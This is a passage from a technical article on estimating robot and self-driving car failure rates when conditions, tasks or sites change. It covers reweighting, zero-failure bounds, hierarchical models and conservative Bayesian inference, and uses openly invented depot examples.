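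The correction also changed as the service grew. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so comparing the cars with the county average would have overstated their safety relative to human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that after the commercial launch, the human crash rate where the cars drove was more than 30% above the county's. A deployment record can therefore need different weights for different months.

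Chen and colleagues reweight the human record, so their result doesn't predict how Waymo's cars would do in another city. Predicting that would require the cars' own crash rate in each kind of place, and the cars have had too few serious crashes to estimate those rates. The human record covers far more driving, so it is much easier to split by kind of place.

A factory could use the same method to compare its robots with its workers. Suppose that people handle the packages on the depot's harder line and fail on 0.2% of boxes, 0.5% of bags and 1% of plastic (invented figures). Their overall failure rate is 0.48%, higher than the robot's 0.33% on the easy line, because their mix of packages is harder. With the robot's mix, people would fail on only about 0.23%. On the harder line, the robot would fail about six times as often as they do.

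### Finding the new mix

For reweighting, we also need to know how often each condition occurs in the new job, preferably before the robot starts work there. Shipping records may show how many plastic packages a line handles, but how often conditions occur together matters too. Suppose that 40 of the robot's 50 attempts with plastic were in daylight, with two failures, and 10 were at night, with three. The failure rates are then 5% by day and 30% by night. Suppose also that a fifth of packages on the new line are plastic, a quarter of the work is at night, and darkness makes no difference with boxes and bags. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere between 1.8%, if all the plastic arrives by day, and 6.8%, if it all arrives at night.

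Wiesbrock proposes a way to describe such combinations without estimating the frequency of each one separately. The modeller states how often each feature occurs by itself and how some features depend on others, for example how the weather affects the number of pedestrians. An algorithm then assigns probabilities to the combinations. Wiesbrock develops the method for driverless trains, where the conditions include the type of line, the weather, the signals and anything that might be on the track. The modeller can sort existing test results into the model's classes and reweight them, but Wiesbrock warns that their statistical significance has to be recalculated.

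Data on combinations of conditions can be hard to get, as Waymo's adjustment shows. Chen and colleagues also reweighted San Francisco's human crash rate by time of day, because 40.5% of Waymo's miles were between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% of human miles. This raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 7%. They expect place and time to interact, but they had to adjust for each separately because the mileage data for individual roads did not include the time of day.

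Once the robot is at work, its own log shows how often each condition occurs. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) proposes collecting these counts from a whole fleet of self-driving cars, so that the estimated mix updates faster when cars enter a new city. However, its formula adds new counts to old ones, so the estimate can be slow to change after a move. If the depot's robot handled 500 packages on the new line, 100 of them plastic, the combined log would put the share of plastic at 1.4%, when it is 20% on the new line. After a known move, restarting the count makes more sense.

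If the proportions are uncertain, a cautious buyer can use the worst mix that seems possible. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, do this to decide which parts of a program to test before release, when nobody yet knows how customers will use it. They allow each part's share of use to vary between set limits and plan for the least favourable combination. If boxes and bags could each make up 30% to 50% of the new line's packages, and plastic 10% to 30%, the worst mix would be 30% boxes, 40% bags and 30% plastic. With that mix, the robot's failure rate would be about 3.8%.

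### Clean records with the wrong mix

Reweighting doesn't help when a record contains no failures, because the estimate is zero for every mix. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive an upper bound for this case. They had in mind software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers correct and completely retest such software after any failure, so the final test record never contains one. Musa modelled the effect of a changed mix in 1994, but his model relied on failures seen during testing.

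Bishop and Povyakalo's bound on the failure probability in the new use is

ln(1/α) × the largest value of Q(c)/n(c),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. For 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 3.00, the same number as in the rule of three.

At this level of confidence, a clean record is plausible only if the expected number of failures in it was no more than about 3. Those 3 expected failures could be split among the conditions in any way, depending on the failure probability in each. In the worst case, all 3 belong to the condition whose share of the new job is largest relative to the number of tests it has had.

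If the depot's 10,000 attempts had all succeeded, that condition would be clear plastic. Three expected failures in 50 attempts give a failure probability of 6%. Plastic makes up 20% of the new job, so the bound would be 1.2%, compared with 0.03% for the old mix.

The bound is 40 times as high because the largest weight is 40. Bishop and Povyakalo describe this as reducing the number of relevant tests from 10,000 to 10,000/40, or 250. That is the largest number of attempts one could select from the record in the new proportions: 100 boxes, 100 bags and all 50 plastic packages.

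Using the effective sample size of 1,014 here would be a mistake, because dividing 3 by it gives a bound of 0.3%, a quarter of the correct one. An earlier formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, which Bishop and Povyakalo criticise, does the same calculation. It multiplies ln(1/α) by ΣQ(c)²/n(c), which equals 1 divided by the effective sample size. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, the true bound is 4.0%, but Ehrenberger's formula gives about 0.6% when calculated from their figures. They print 0.2%, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).

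That example has five classes of demand and 3,000 clean tests, only six of them in the rarest class. If the mix in use matches the mix in the tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, the true bound is the 4.0% above, and the paper's simpler formula gives 5.1%. Another 300 clean tests of that class would reduce the bound to about 0.2%.

The bound doesn't apply to the depot's actual record, which has 33 failures. Few robots will have a record free of ordinary failures, but many will have one free of serious safety events. For those records, Bishop and Povyakalo give a version of the bound that uses hours instead of tests. Suppose a robot has worked for 1,250 hours without a serious event, with someone within reach for 25 of those hours (an invented split). In its next job, someone will be within reach half the time. The upper bound on the rate of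 serious events rises from one in 417 hours to one in about 17, because the record has only 25 hours of evidence about working near people.

### Conditions that are missing from the record

Suppose cardboard tubes, which the robot has never handled, will make up 10% of the packages on the new line. The other 90% keep their proportions of 40/40/20. The failure rate is then

0.90 × 2.84% + 0.10 × f(tubes).

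The log contains no information about f(tubes), which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be from about 2.6% to 12.6%. Allowing for the uncertainty about plastic widens the range to between 1.4% and 14.7%. More attempts with boxes, bags and plastic would narrow the range, but never to less than 10 percentage points, because tubes make up 10% of packages.

Even so, the calculation can help the depot decide. If the depot can accept an overall failure rate of 5%, it can tolerate failures on up to about 24% of tubes. Showing that the robot fails on fewer than a quarter of tubes might be much easier than estimating its failure rate on them precisely.

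Leaving the tubes out and reporting 2.84% assumes that the robot fails on tubes as often as it does on the average package of a type it has handled before. The assumption does little harm when the missing share is tiny. Chen and colleagues left out squares for which they had no human mileage, but these contained only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles. A missing condition can also be too large to leave out. Waymo's earlier benchmarks covered only surface streets, so Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, had to build new ones for freeways.

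Some formulas produce an estimate even where there are no test data, without making the gap obvious. Haensel and colleagues estimate the failure probability after t successful tests as 1/(2 + t), a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace. With no tests, the estimate is 50%. Applied to the tubes, it would give an overall failure rate of 7.6%. The 50% comes from assuming in advance that all failure probabilities are equally likely, not from any data about the robot.

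### When the failures are not broken down

Companies that publish a failure rate rarely break it down by condition. A buyer who knows only the overall rate, the old mix and the new mix can't calculate the 2.84%, but can still calculate an upper bound on the new rate.

One limit uses the largest weight. Since Q(c) = P(c) × w(c),

R(Q) = Σ P(c) × w(c) × f(c) ≤ w_max × Σ P(c) × f(c) = w_max × R(P).

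In the example, w_max is 40, so the failure rate on the new line is at most 40 × 0.33%, or 13.2%. It would reach that bound if all 33 failures had involved plastic, because the robot would then have failed on 66% of plastic packages, which make up a fifth of the new job.

Another limit uses the difference between the mixes:

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [Q(c) − P(c)] × f(c).

Only conditions that become more common can raise the failure rate, and f(c) is never more than 1. The increase is therefore at most the total growth in the shares of those conditions, which is the total variation distance between the two mixes. Bags gain 30.5 percentage points and plastic gains 19.5, so the distance is 0.5. The failure rate on the new line is at most 0.33% plus 50 percentage points, or about 50%.

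This second limit is so high because it allows for the possibility that every additional bag and plastic package will fail, however rarely the robot failed with bags before. Even a small change in the mix can make this limit useless for a reliable robot. If one package in 100 changed from a box to a bag, the robot's failure rate would rise from 0.33% to about 0.35%. The limit based on the largest weight would be 0.36%, while the one based on total variation would be 1.33%, four times the original rate.

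Total variation is more useful when a very rare condition becomes slightly less rare. If the condition's share grew from 0.001% to 0.1%, and the share of boxes fell by the same amount, its weight would be 100. The limit based on the largest weight would then be 33%, but the limit based on total variation would be only 0.43%. Total variation also gives a limit when a condition is missing from the record and its weight is therefore infinite. With 10% tubes, though, that limit is about 54%, much worse than the 12.6% from splitting the record.

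Both limits assume that the 0.33% is exact, so a careful buyer would replace it with its upper confidence bound. Either way, the gap between 13.2% and 2.84% is a good reason to ask the supplier to break down its failures by condition.

### How the assumptions fail for robots

The log has to record conditions for successful attempts as well as failed ones. A list of failures would show that five of the 33, about 15%, involved plastic. Only a list of all attempts shows that plastic was 0.5% of the work, and so 30 times as common among the failures as among all attempts. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out that American regulators require operators of self-driving cars to report crashes but not miles driven. For that reason, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that self-driving and human-driven cars have. This comparison can include every operator that reports,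 but it can't establish whose cars crash more often.

The adjustment also requires knowing the exposure under each condition, not just the total. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that comparisons per mile still depend on geography and operating conditions. If the depot's log had left out the time of day, nobody could correct for a new line that handled half its plastic at night. The new line's failure rate would be 4.3%, but the reweighted estimate would still be 2.84%.

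If a robot labels objects using its own cameras and has trouble seeing clear plastic, it may record the plastic as something else, particularly when it fails to pick the plastic up. The log would then understate both how common clear plastic was and how often the robot failed with it. Someone could check a sample of the images by hand, including some from failed attempts.

Wiesbrock advises dividing conditions into classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, though he admits that this can hardly be done systematically. Five features that each take four values give 1,024 combinations, so a record of 10,000 attempts would have fewer than ten for each on average, and none for many of them. Coarser classes contain more attempts each, but Chen and colleagues warn that large squares and long time periods can remove the effect of the adjustment, because they average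 over the differences it is meant to correct.

The failure probability within a condition can also change, for example if workers on the old line moved crumpled plastic packages by hand, or if engineers have since retrained the policy. If the robot might fail up to twice as often in every condition, the estimate for the new line could be as high as 5.7%.

The new mix can change f(c), because the robot would drop more packages and the dropped packages could get in the way of later attempts. If the attempt after each drop had a 20% chance (an invented figure) of failing, whatever the package, the overall failure rate on the new line would be about half a percentage point higher than the reweighted estimate.

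A site can test these assumptions on its own records if its mix has changed before. If the share of bags at the depot doubled in December, the depot could apply its failure rates from earlier months to December's mix and compare the predicted number of failures with the actual count. If it predicted 100 failures and counted 160, chance would be an unlikely explanation unless the failures came in clusters. Something else had probably changed, such as the bags themselves or the temporary staff who loaded them. A correct prediction would support using the log for other changes in the share of bags, but not for tubes, which the robot still wouldn't have handled.

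## Predicting a task or site that is not in the record

The depot has to forecast the robot's failure rate on tubes from the packages it has already handled. The depot knows how much the rate differs between boxes, bags and plastic, and can assume that tubes will differ from these by a similar amount. The same reasoning applies to a new task or factory. Each task or site in the record is one example of how the rate can vary, so a forecast from five sites is based on five examples, however many attempts the robot made at each. Failure rates in this section are again probabilities per attempt.

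### Why sites matter more than attempts

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, derive a formula that separates the two. Suppose a robot makes J attempts at each of K sites, which someone has picked at random from all the sites of interest. The variance of its average failure rate is

(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² is the variance of the true failure rate from site to site, and B is the average variance of a single attempt's outcome at a given site. More attempts at the same sites shrink only B/J. The variance never falls below σ²/K, and only more sites can lower that floor.

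In an invented example, a robot's failure rate averages 3% across sites, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An estimate of that average from 10,000 attempts at one site will typically be off by 2 points. Dividing the same number of attempts evenly among ten sites reduces the typical error to 0.65 points, and dividing them among 100 sites reduces it to 0.26. Even someone who knew the average exactly would typically be off by 2 points when predicting the failure rate at the next site.

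Gläßer and colleagues tested two robots on an IKEA shelf. A program chose random arrangements of doors and drawers, and two laboratories built them. Boston Dynamics' Spot opened about 88% of the drawers overall, compared with 64% for Hello Robot's Stretch 3. But Spot opened 65% in one subset of arrangements and 100% in another, and Stretch did better in its best subset than Spot did in its worst. If the robots' 376 attempts at drawers had been independent, the margin of error for the difference between the robots would have been about 9 percentage points (calculated from the published rates). The researchers' interval has a margin of about 20 points because it accounts for the small number of arrangements, six for one robot and eight for the other.

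Repeating trials of the same setup can add almost nothing to a prediction about a new one. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm tried 27 combinations of starting position and goal, five times each. Under one of the two control methods, the five tries at any given combination always had the same outcome. Those 135 trials were therefore no more useful for predicting a 28th combination than a single trial of each of the 27 would have been.

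Testing two robots at the same sites is a good way to choose between them, because the difficulty of each site affects both. It does not help much in predicting how often either will fail at the next site.

### Two results that need no model

Sites are exchangeable if, before looking at the data, nothing distinguishes which will be harder. Under this assumption, each of the n recorded sites and the next one is equally likely to have the highest failure rate. The chance that the next site is worse than all the recorded ones is therefore

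1/(n + 1),

ignoring ties. It is one half after one site and 1/31, or about 3%, after thirty. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) uses the same kind of argument to predict a measurement on a new patient from measurements on earlier ones. One of its methods needs only one measurement per patient, but it needs a minimum number of patients. Suppose a robot buyer wants an upper limit on the failure rate that the next site has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. The buyer needs records from at least 19 sites, because 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. With fewer sites, this argument supports no limit below 100%.

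Often the buyer already has a limit in mind and wants to know how many sites would break it. Call those sites unacceptable, and let q be their share of all sites. If someone picks n sites at random, the chance that none is unacceptable is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Recorded sites | Chance that the next is worse than all of them | Upper bound on the share of unacceptable sites, if none was |
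|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 2% | 5% |

The bound comes from the earlier zero-failure calculation, with sites counted instead of attempts. Each site still needs enough attempts to show that it was acceptable. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, that takes about 300 attempts without a failure at each site. Further attempts at the same sites do not lower the bound.

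What counts as a site depends on the prediction. ZhaoFeng's Kuavo robots work at 15 workstations in one workshop. If the workstations are exchangeable, a sixteenth in the same workshop has a 1/16 chance of being worse than all 15. For a prediction about a different factory, the whole workshop counts as one site, so by the same reasoning the chance that the new factory is worse is 1/2.

### Estimating a common distribution

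Neither result says how bad the next site could be. A hierarchical model does, because it uses the size of each failure rate as well as the order. It has two levels:

- Each task j has its own failure rate, θⱼ, which comes from a distribution common to all the tasks.
- The robot's failures in nⱼ attempts at task j follow the binomial distribution with probability θⱼ.

The analyst estimates the common distribution from all the tasks together. She can then use it to improve the reliability estimate for each recorded task and to predict the robot's reliability on a new one.

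Suppose a robot has made 200 attempts at each of five tasks and failed on 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 8% of them (invented figures). The simplest approach, complete pooling, treats the tasks as one. This gives 25 failures in 1,000 attempts, a rate of 2.5% with an upper bound of 3.5%. But that bound assumes that every task has the same failure rate, which is hard to believe when one task had 1 failure and another had 16. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools robot trials to summarise a benchmark, and notes that the resulting curves do not show variation across tasks. Pooling is reasonable for describing tasks already tested, but the pooled bound would be far too low for a new task.

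At the other extreme, one can estimate each task from its own attempts alone, which provides no prediction for a sixth task. Partial pooling lies between the two. If the common distribution is a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities, the version that best fits the five tasks has parameters of about 1.27 and 49.5. Each task's estimate is then

(failures + 1.27) / (attempts + 50.8).

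This is like adding about 51 attempts at the average failure rate to each task's record.

| Task | Failures in 200 attempts | Observed rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| B | 2 | 1% | 1.3% |
| C | 2 | 1% | 1.3% |
| D | 4 | 2% | 2.1% |
| E | 16 | 8% | 6.9% |
| Sixth task | No attempts | – | 2.5% on average, with a 90% range of 0.2% to 6.8% |

The extreme rates move towards the average because luck probably contributed to each. A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting such models, illustrates this with 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had the highest hit rate over the first 45 at-bats, at 40%, but his rate fell to 35% over the rest of the season. Max Alvis had the lowest, at 16%, and his rate then rose to 20% (percentages calculated from the tutorial's counts).

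For the sixth task, partial pooling gives the same average failure rate as complete pooling but a much wider range. Even 20 attempts at the new task would change the estimate. If all of them succeeded, it would fall from 2.5% to 1.8%, and if two failed, it would rise to 4.6%. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops a way to combine a few observations from a new group with records from other groups without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

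### How much the shape matters with five tasks

The 0.2% to 6.8% range depends on using a beta distribution. A common alternative is a normal distribution for the log-odds of failure, ln[θ/(1 − θ)]. The table below is for a robot that has now made so many attempts at the five tasks that their failure rates are known exactly. It gives the chance that a sixth task has a higher failure rate than any of the five, and the chance that its failure rate is above 20%, as the rate for plugging in cables was in an earlier example.

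| Assumed distribution | Chance of a failure rate above 8% | Chance of a failure rate above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, best fit | 3% | 0.01% |
| Normal log-odds, best fit | 4% | 0.2% |
| Normal log-odds, allowing for uncertainty about its mean and spread | 11% | 4% |
| No assumed shape, only exchangeability | 17% | No estimate |

The two fitted distributions give nearly the same chance at the 8% level, where there is a recorded task, but at 20%, where there is none, one gives a chance about 20 times as high as the other. The third row uses the same shape as the second but allows for the uncertainty in estimating a distribution's spread from only five numbers. This raises the chance of a very bad task from about one in 500 to one in 25. More attempts at the same five tasks would not change any of these figures.

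Bayesian analysts give the uncertain spread a prior distribution, which describes the values they consider plausible before seeing the data. With few groups, the choice of prior can strongly affect the answer. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, compares three priors that analysts had intended to be neutral, using data on coaching programmes in eight schools. One gave a noticeably lower estimate of how much the programmes' effects differed than another did. He also shows that a uniform prior on the spread yields a usable result only with at least three groups, so analysts with data on one or two tasks have to use judgement to estimate the spread.

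Methods without a prior also have trouble with few groups. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015), in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*, warn that maximum-likelihood estimates of the variation between groups are then often degenerate. In a simple model, the estimate can be zero, which amounts to complete pooling. There is no settled default prior either. Gelman's 2006 paper recommends a uniform prior, or a half-t prior when there are few groups. A 2018 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favours a half-normal, which makes very large spreads less likely. Anyone who publishes a prediction from five tasks should therefore show how it changes under at least two reasonable assumptions.

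### Models of many tasks in robot research

Robotics researchers have begun to use such models, though mostly to compare policies. Gläßer and colleagues use a hierarchical model of the log-odds of success, with a random effect for each shelf arrangement, to check their comparison of Spot and Stretch. *ChunkTrust* (2026) tests a way of adjusting how many planned movements a robot carries out before replanning. The method raised the success rate across 50 simulated tasks from 56.7% to 63.5%. Resampling whole tasks gave a 95% interval of 3.75 to 9.95 percentage points for this gain.

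That interval is for the average gain over many tasks. Success fell on nine of the 50 tasks. Some of those declines may be due to chance, but a positive average gain doesn't guarantee an improvement on a new task.

In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) try to predict which tasks will be hard for a policy. They train a small neural network on the results of earlier trials to estimate the outcome for any combination of policy and task. Their data include five policies on 81 tasks, four policies on 29 tasks, and ten policies on 50 simulated tasks. The network receives a numerical summary of each task's written description, with extra weight on the verbs. Without that weighting, the summaries relied too much on nouns, so different actions on similar objects had similar summaries.

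Descriptions improved the predictions compared with random labels. The benefit was clearer for the 81 tasks, many of which differed only in the object to pick up, than for the 29. But labels fitted to the full set of results did better still, so the descriptions missed part of what makes tasks similar. A buyer can't fit labels for a new task, because nobody has its results yet. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a picture of the starting scene might supply some of the missing information.

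Predictions by analogy have gone wrong in spaceflight. Engineers often have to estimate a new part's failure rate from experience with other equipment. Owens and de Weck report that several of these estimates proved too low on the International Space Station. Planners who relied on them would have packed too few spares.

### Whether the sites are really exchangeable

The calculations so far assume that nobody could have guessed which sites would be harder, but companies usually choose their first sites because they expect them to be easy. Suppose a robot maker has 20 interested customers, ranks their sites correctly by difficulty and starts with the ten easiest. The next site is then certain to be worse than all ten, but the formula puts the chance of that at 1/11. A hierarchical model would also be too optimistic, because it would estimate both the average and the spread from the easier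 half of the sites.

Companies also add new tasks because the old ones worked. In an invented example, a factory tries its robot on one task after another and keeps the acceptable ones, those with failure rates below 2%. After a year, the robot has eight tasks, all acceptable. The formula gives an upper bound of 31% on the share of unacceptable tasks. But if the factory also tried and dropped eight others, half of the tasks it tried were unacceptable. An estimate for a new task therefore has to include abandoned tasks as well as unreported sites.

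Selection may partly explain why Xiaomi's two newer jobs have lower success rates than its first, though three jobs are too few to tell. If the three jobs were exchangeable, the first would have the best rate a third of the time by chance. The bias can also make the record underestimate success rates on later jobs. A factory may start with its worst job because nobody wants to do it, or a later site may benefit from a better policy.

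Some methods also require attempts within a site to be exchangeable. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume a form of exchangeability that covers both sites and attempts within a site. A robot that improves during its first month violates this assumption, because its early attempts are more likely to fail than its later ones.

One remedy is to group similar tasks or sites and predict from the matching group. Gläßer and colleagues analyse doors and drawers separately. Stretch opened 64% of the drawers but only 18% of the doors, so someone predicting its success on a new arrangement of doors should ignore the drawers. A factory could similarly separate rigid parts from soft ones, or new racks from old. But this leaves fewer sites in each group, and it accounts only for differences that somebody has noticed.

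Choosing sites at random is more reliable. If a buyer has 40 stations, picks ten at random and finds all ten acceptable, expectations about difficulty can't have biased the choice. The buyer can then say with 95% confidence that no more than nine of the other 30 are unacceptable. This bound is loose but valid. It applies only to the 40 stations the buyer sampled from. For the same reason, Figure's 30 rented homes, all in one region, provide little evidence about homes elsewhere.

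A similar restriction applies to more elaborate methods. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, obtain valid confidence intervals by assuming that the test environments are independent draws from the distribution they want to learn about. They call judging reliability in a new distribution of environments a remaining core challenge.

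### Tasks assembled from recorded skills

Sometimes a new task consists of steps that the robot has already performed in other jobs, such as opening a drawer, picking up a part and placing it in a tray. The probability that the whole task succeeds is the product

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …,

where each p is the probability that a step succeeds once all the earlier steps have. If there are 20 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts at each skill would therefore fail almost once in five attempts at the task.

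Retrying failed steps raises that figure. If the robot notices every failed step and can try it once more with the same 99% chance of success, it completes the whole task 99.8% of the time. If it can retry only half of its failures, perhaps because the other half leave the part on the floor, the figure is about 90%. A record that counts only the final outcome of each step may already include retries, in which case adding them would count them twice.

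When failures share a cause, the product of the step success rates can also be too low. Suppose the robot makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten, but fails 10% of steps on the tenth, when its camera is dirty. Each step still fails 1% of the time on average, but the whole task now succeeds about 91% of the time because the failures happen on the same few days.

Errors passed from one step to the next lower the figure. A step can succeed by its own standard and still leave the part slightly crooked for the next. In an invented example, if this happens after one step in ten, and the next step then succeeds only 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 69% of the time. The original record would not show the problem if a person or a fixture had straightened the part before each attempt. Agia's method for planning sequences of skills accounts for this dependence. It aims to maximise the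 probability that the whole sequence succeeds, which it approximates by multiplying learned values for the individual skills.

*RoboHiMan* (2025) compares robots' success at single skills with their success at tasks composed of several. At the first of its four levels of training data, 3D-Diffuser-Actor-RP succeeded at 75.9% of single-skill tasks but only 0.4% of composed ones. Independent failures would explain this drop only if the composed tasks had about 20 skills each. At the fourth level, the same system succeeded at 89.8% of single-skill tasks and 33.5% of composed ones. Another system, RVT2-RP, was worse than 3D-Diffuser-Actor-RP at single skills at the first level (59.0%) but far better at composed tasks (28.1%). A buyer who compared the two at that level by multiplying their single-skill rates would have picked the system that was worse at composed tasks.

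If engineers record how far each attempt gets, they can measure each stage of a task under the conditions that earlier stages create. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports the share of trials that complete each stage of a long task, where the robot can attempt a stage only after finishing the ones before it. Dividing a stage's share by the previous stage's share gives the success rate among trials that reached that stage. If 90% of attempts complete the third stage and 72% complete the fourth (invented figures), the fourth stage succeeds in 80% of the attempts that reach it. If the robot succeeds at the fourth stage's skill 99% of the time in its old job, engineers should look at how the third stage leaves the part.

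## Using judgement that the new setting is no worse

The methods above need records from several tasks or sites, but a buyer often has a record from only one. An engineer may then judge that the new setting is no harder than the old one and count the old record as evidence about the new job. This judgement may well be right, but it is hard to say how much confidence it justifies.

Conservative Bayesian inference quantifies that confidence by calculating the lowest value consistent with a few stated beliefs and the data. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) because they thought safety claims about software would always depend partly on expert judgement.

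Most published results are for records without failures, so they suit serious safety events better than dropped parts. Below, "failure" means a serious safety event, such as a robot striking someone, unless stated otherwise. Failure rates are again probabilities per attempt.

### One setting and one belief

Suppose a factory requires a robot's failure rate per attempt to be no higher than r = 1/1,000. The robot's engineers aimed for ε = 1/10,000, and an assessor who has reviewed their work has confidence θ = 80% that they achieved it. If the robot then makes n attempts without a failure, how sure should the assessor be that it meets the requirement?

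An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, but the assessor has only one number, the 80%. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that agrees with that number and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence. For a clean record, one can find this worst case by reasoning:

- A robot with failure probability x gets through n attempts without a failure with probability (1 − x)^n. A clean record therefore favours small values of x.
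- The assessor's 80% belongs to values of x up to ε. The record supports these values least if the whole 80% sits at ε itself.
- The remaining 20% belongs to values above ε. A robot between ε and r would still meet the requirement, so the worst case puts none of the 20% there.
- Among the values above r, the record counts least against the smallest. The worst case therefore puts the whole 20% just above r.

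Bayes' theorem then gives the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the requirement:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n].

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001, r = 0.001 and n = 200, the formula gives about 0.827, so the 200 clean attempts have raised the assessor's confidence by less than three percentage points. By the same formula, reaching 95% would take about 1,730 clean attempts, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who started only 50% sure would need about 3,270.

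A strong belief can therefore replace a lot of testing, while a weak one makes the method require more testing than the classical bound. Zhao and colleagues found the same for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death falls to 69 million for someone already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million for someone only 10% sure.

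Even a very long record without failures can't support a claim stricter than the engineers' goal, ε. The assessor has no stated reason to think that the robot does any better than ε, so in the worst case the 80% stays at ε.

A single failure means the assessor needs many more attempts. Among good robots, a nearly perfect one is the least likely to fail, so after a failure the worst case may move the 80% from ε down to the lowest failure probability that the assessor considers possible. If that is one in a million (an invented figure), the assessor needs about 8,500 attempts in total to reach 95% confidence with one failure, compared with 1,730 with none.

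The worst-case prior also depends on the question. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the worst prior for "does the robot meet the requirement?" is usually not the worst for "how often should we expect it to fail?". Using the same prior for both questions may therefore give an optimistic answer to one of them.

### Adding evidence from another setting

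*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) extends the method to cases where the record comes from one setting, A, and the claim is about another, B. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there, unchanged, in spring and summer. The paper counts exposure in driving scenarios, which correspond to a robot's attempts.

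The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in setting A, and 80% sure of the same for setting B. She is also 90% sure that its failure probability in B is no higher than in A, and this confidence is called φ. She again wants to support the claim that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000, this time in B.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support the φ of 90% by pointing out that dangerous conditions make up 14% of scenarios in A and only 9% in B. This is a reason to expect B to be safer, but φ cannot be calculated from those two percentages. The car might also do worse in particular summer dangers, such as low sun, even if there are fewer dangers overall.

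They report that 1,000 clean scenarios in A replace about 120 in B, and that further driving in A eventually adds almost no benefit.

### Checking the published figures

The confidence figures in the paper appear too high. For 200 clean scenarios in B and none in A, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844. But with no evidence from A, only the belief about B matters, so the confidence should be the 0.827 from the simple formula. The following prior produces 0.827 and meets all three stated conditions.

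| Share of belief | Failure probability in A | Failure probability in B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 0.001 |
| 10% | Just above 0.001 | Just above 0.001 |

The shares in which A meets the goal of 0.0001 add up to 80%, and so do the shares in which B meets it. B is worse than A only in the 10% where A is perfect, so φ is 90%. The method is supposed to report the lowest confidence that any permitted prior gives, and this prior gives 0.827, so 0.844 is too high.

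The same prior also gives lower figures than the paper when there is evidence from A. The table shows confidence in B after 200 clean scenarios there. The last column is calculated from the stated beliefs.

| Clean scenarios in A | Published confidence | Calculated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 0.827 |
| 1 | – | 0.807 |
| 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | – | 0.858 |
| 10,000 | – | 0.755 |
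| 50,000 | – | 0.053 |

The paper omits the proof of its theorem and refers to similar proofs elsewhere, so it is unclear where the difference comes from. The calculation may have included a further condition that the paper does not list. As the theorem stands, a reader should not use 0.844 or 0.899 as guaranteed lower limits.

The exchange rate is closer to the published figure. By the calculation above, 1,000 clean scenarios in A replace about 160 in B, compared with the published 120. But the benefit peaks at about 2,200 scenarios in A, which replace about 260 in B, and then declines to nothing. The published examples stop at 1,000, before the decline begins.

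More good evidence can reduce confidence here because 10% of the belief is that the car is perfect in A and unacceptable in B. A very long clean record in A fits that possibility better than any other in the table, so that possibility ends up with nearly all the belief. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes this pattern for the same kinds of belief. In its examples, too, confidence drops after the first success in A, rises to a peak and finally falls to zero.

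### Two meanings of "no worse"

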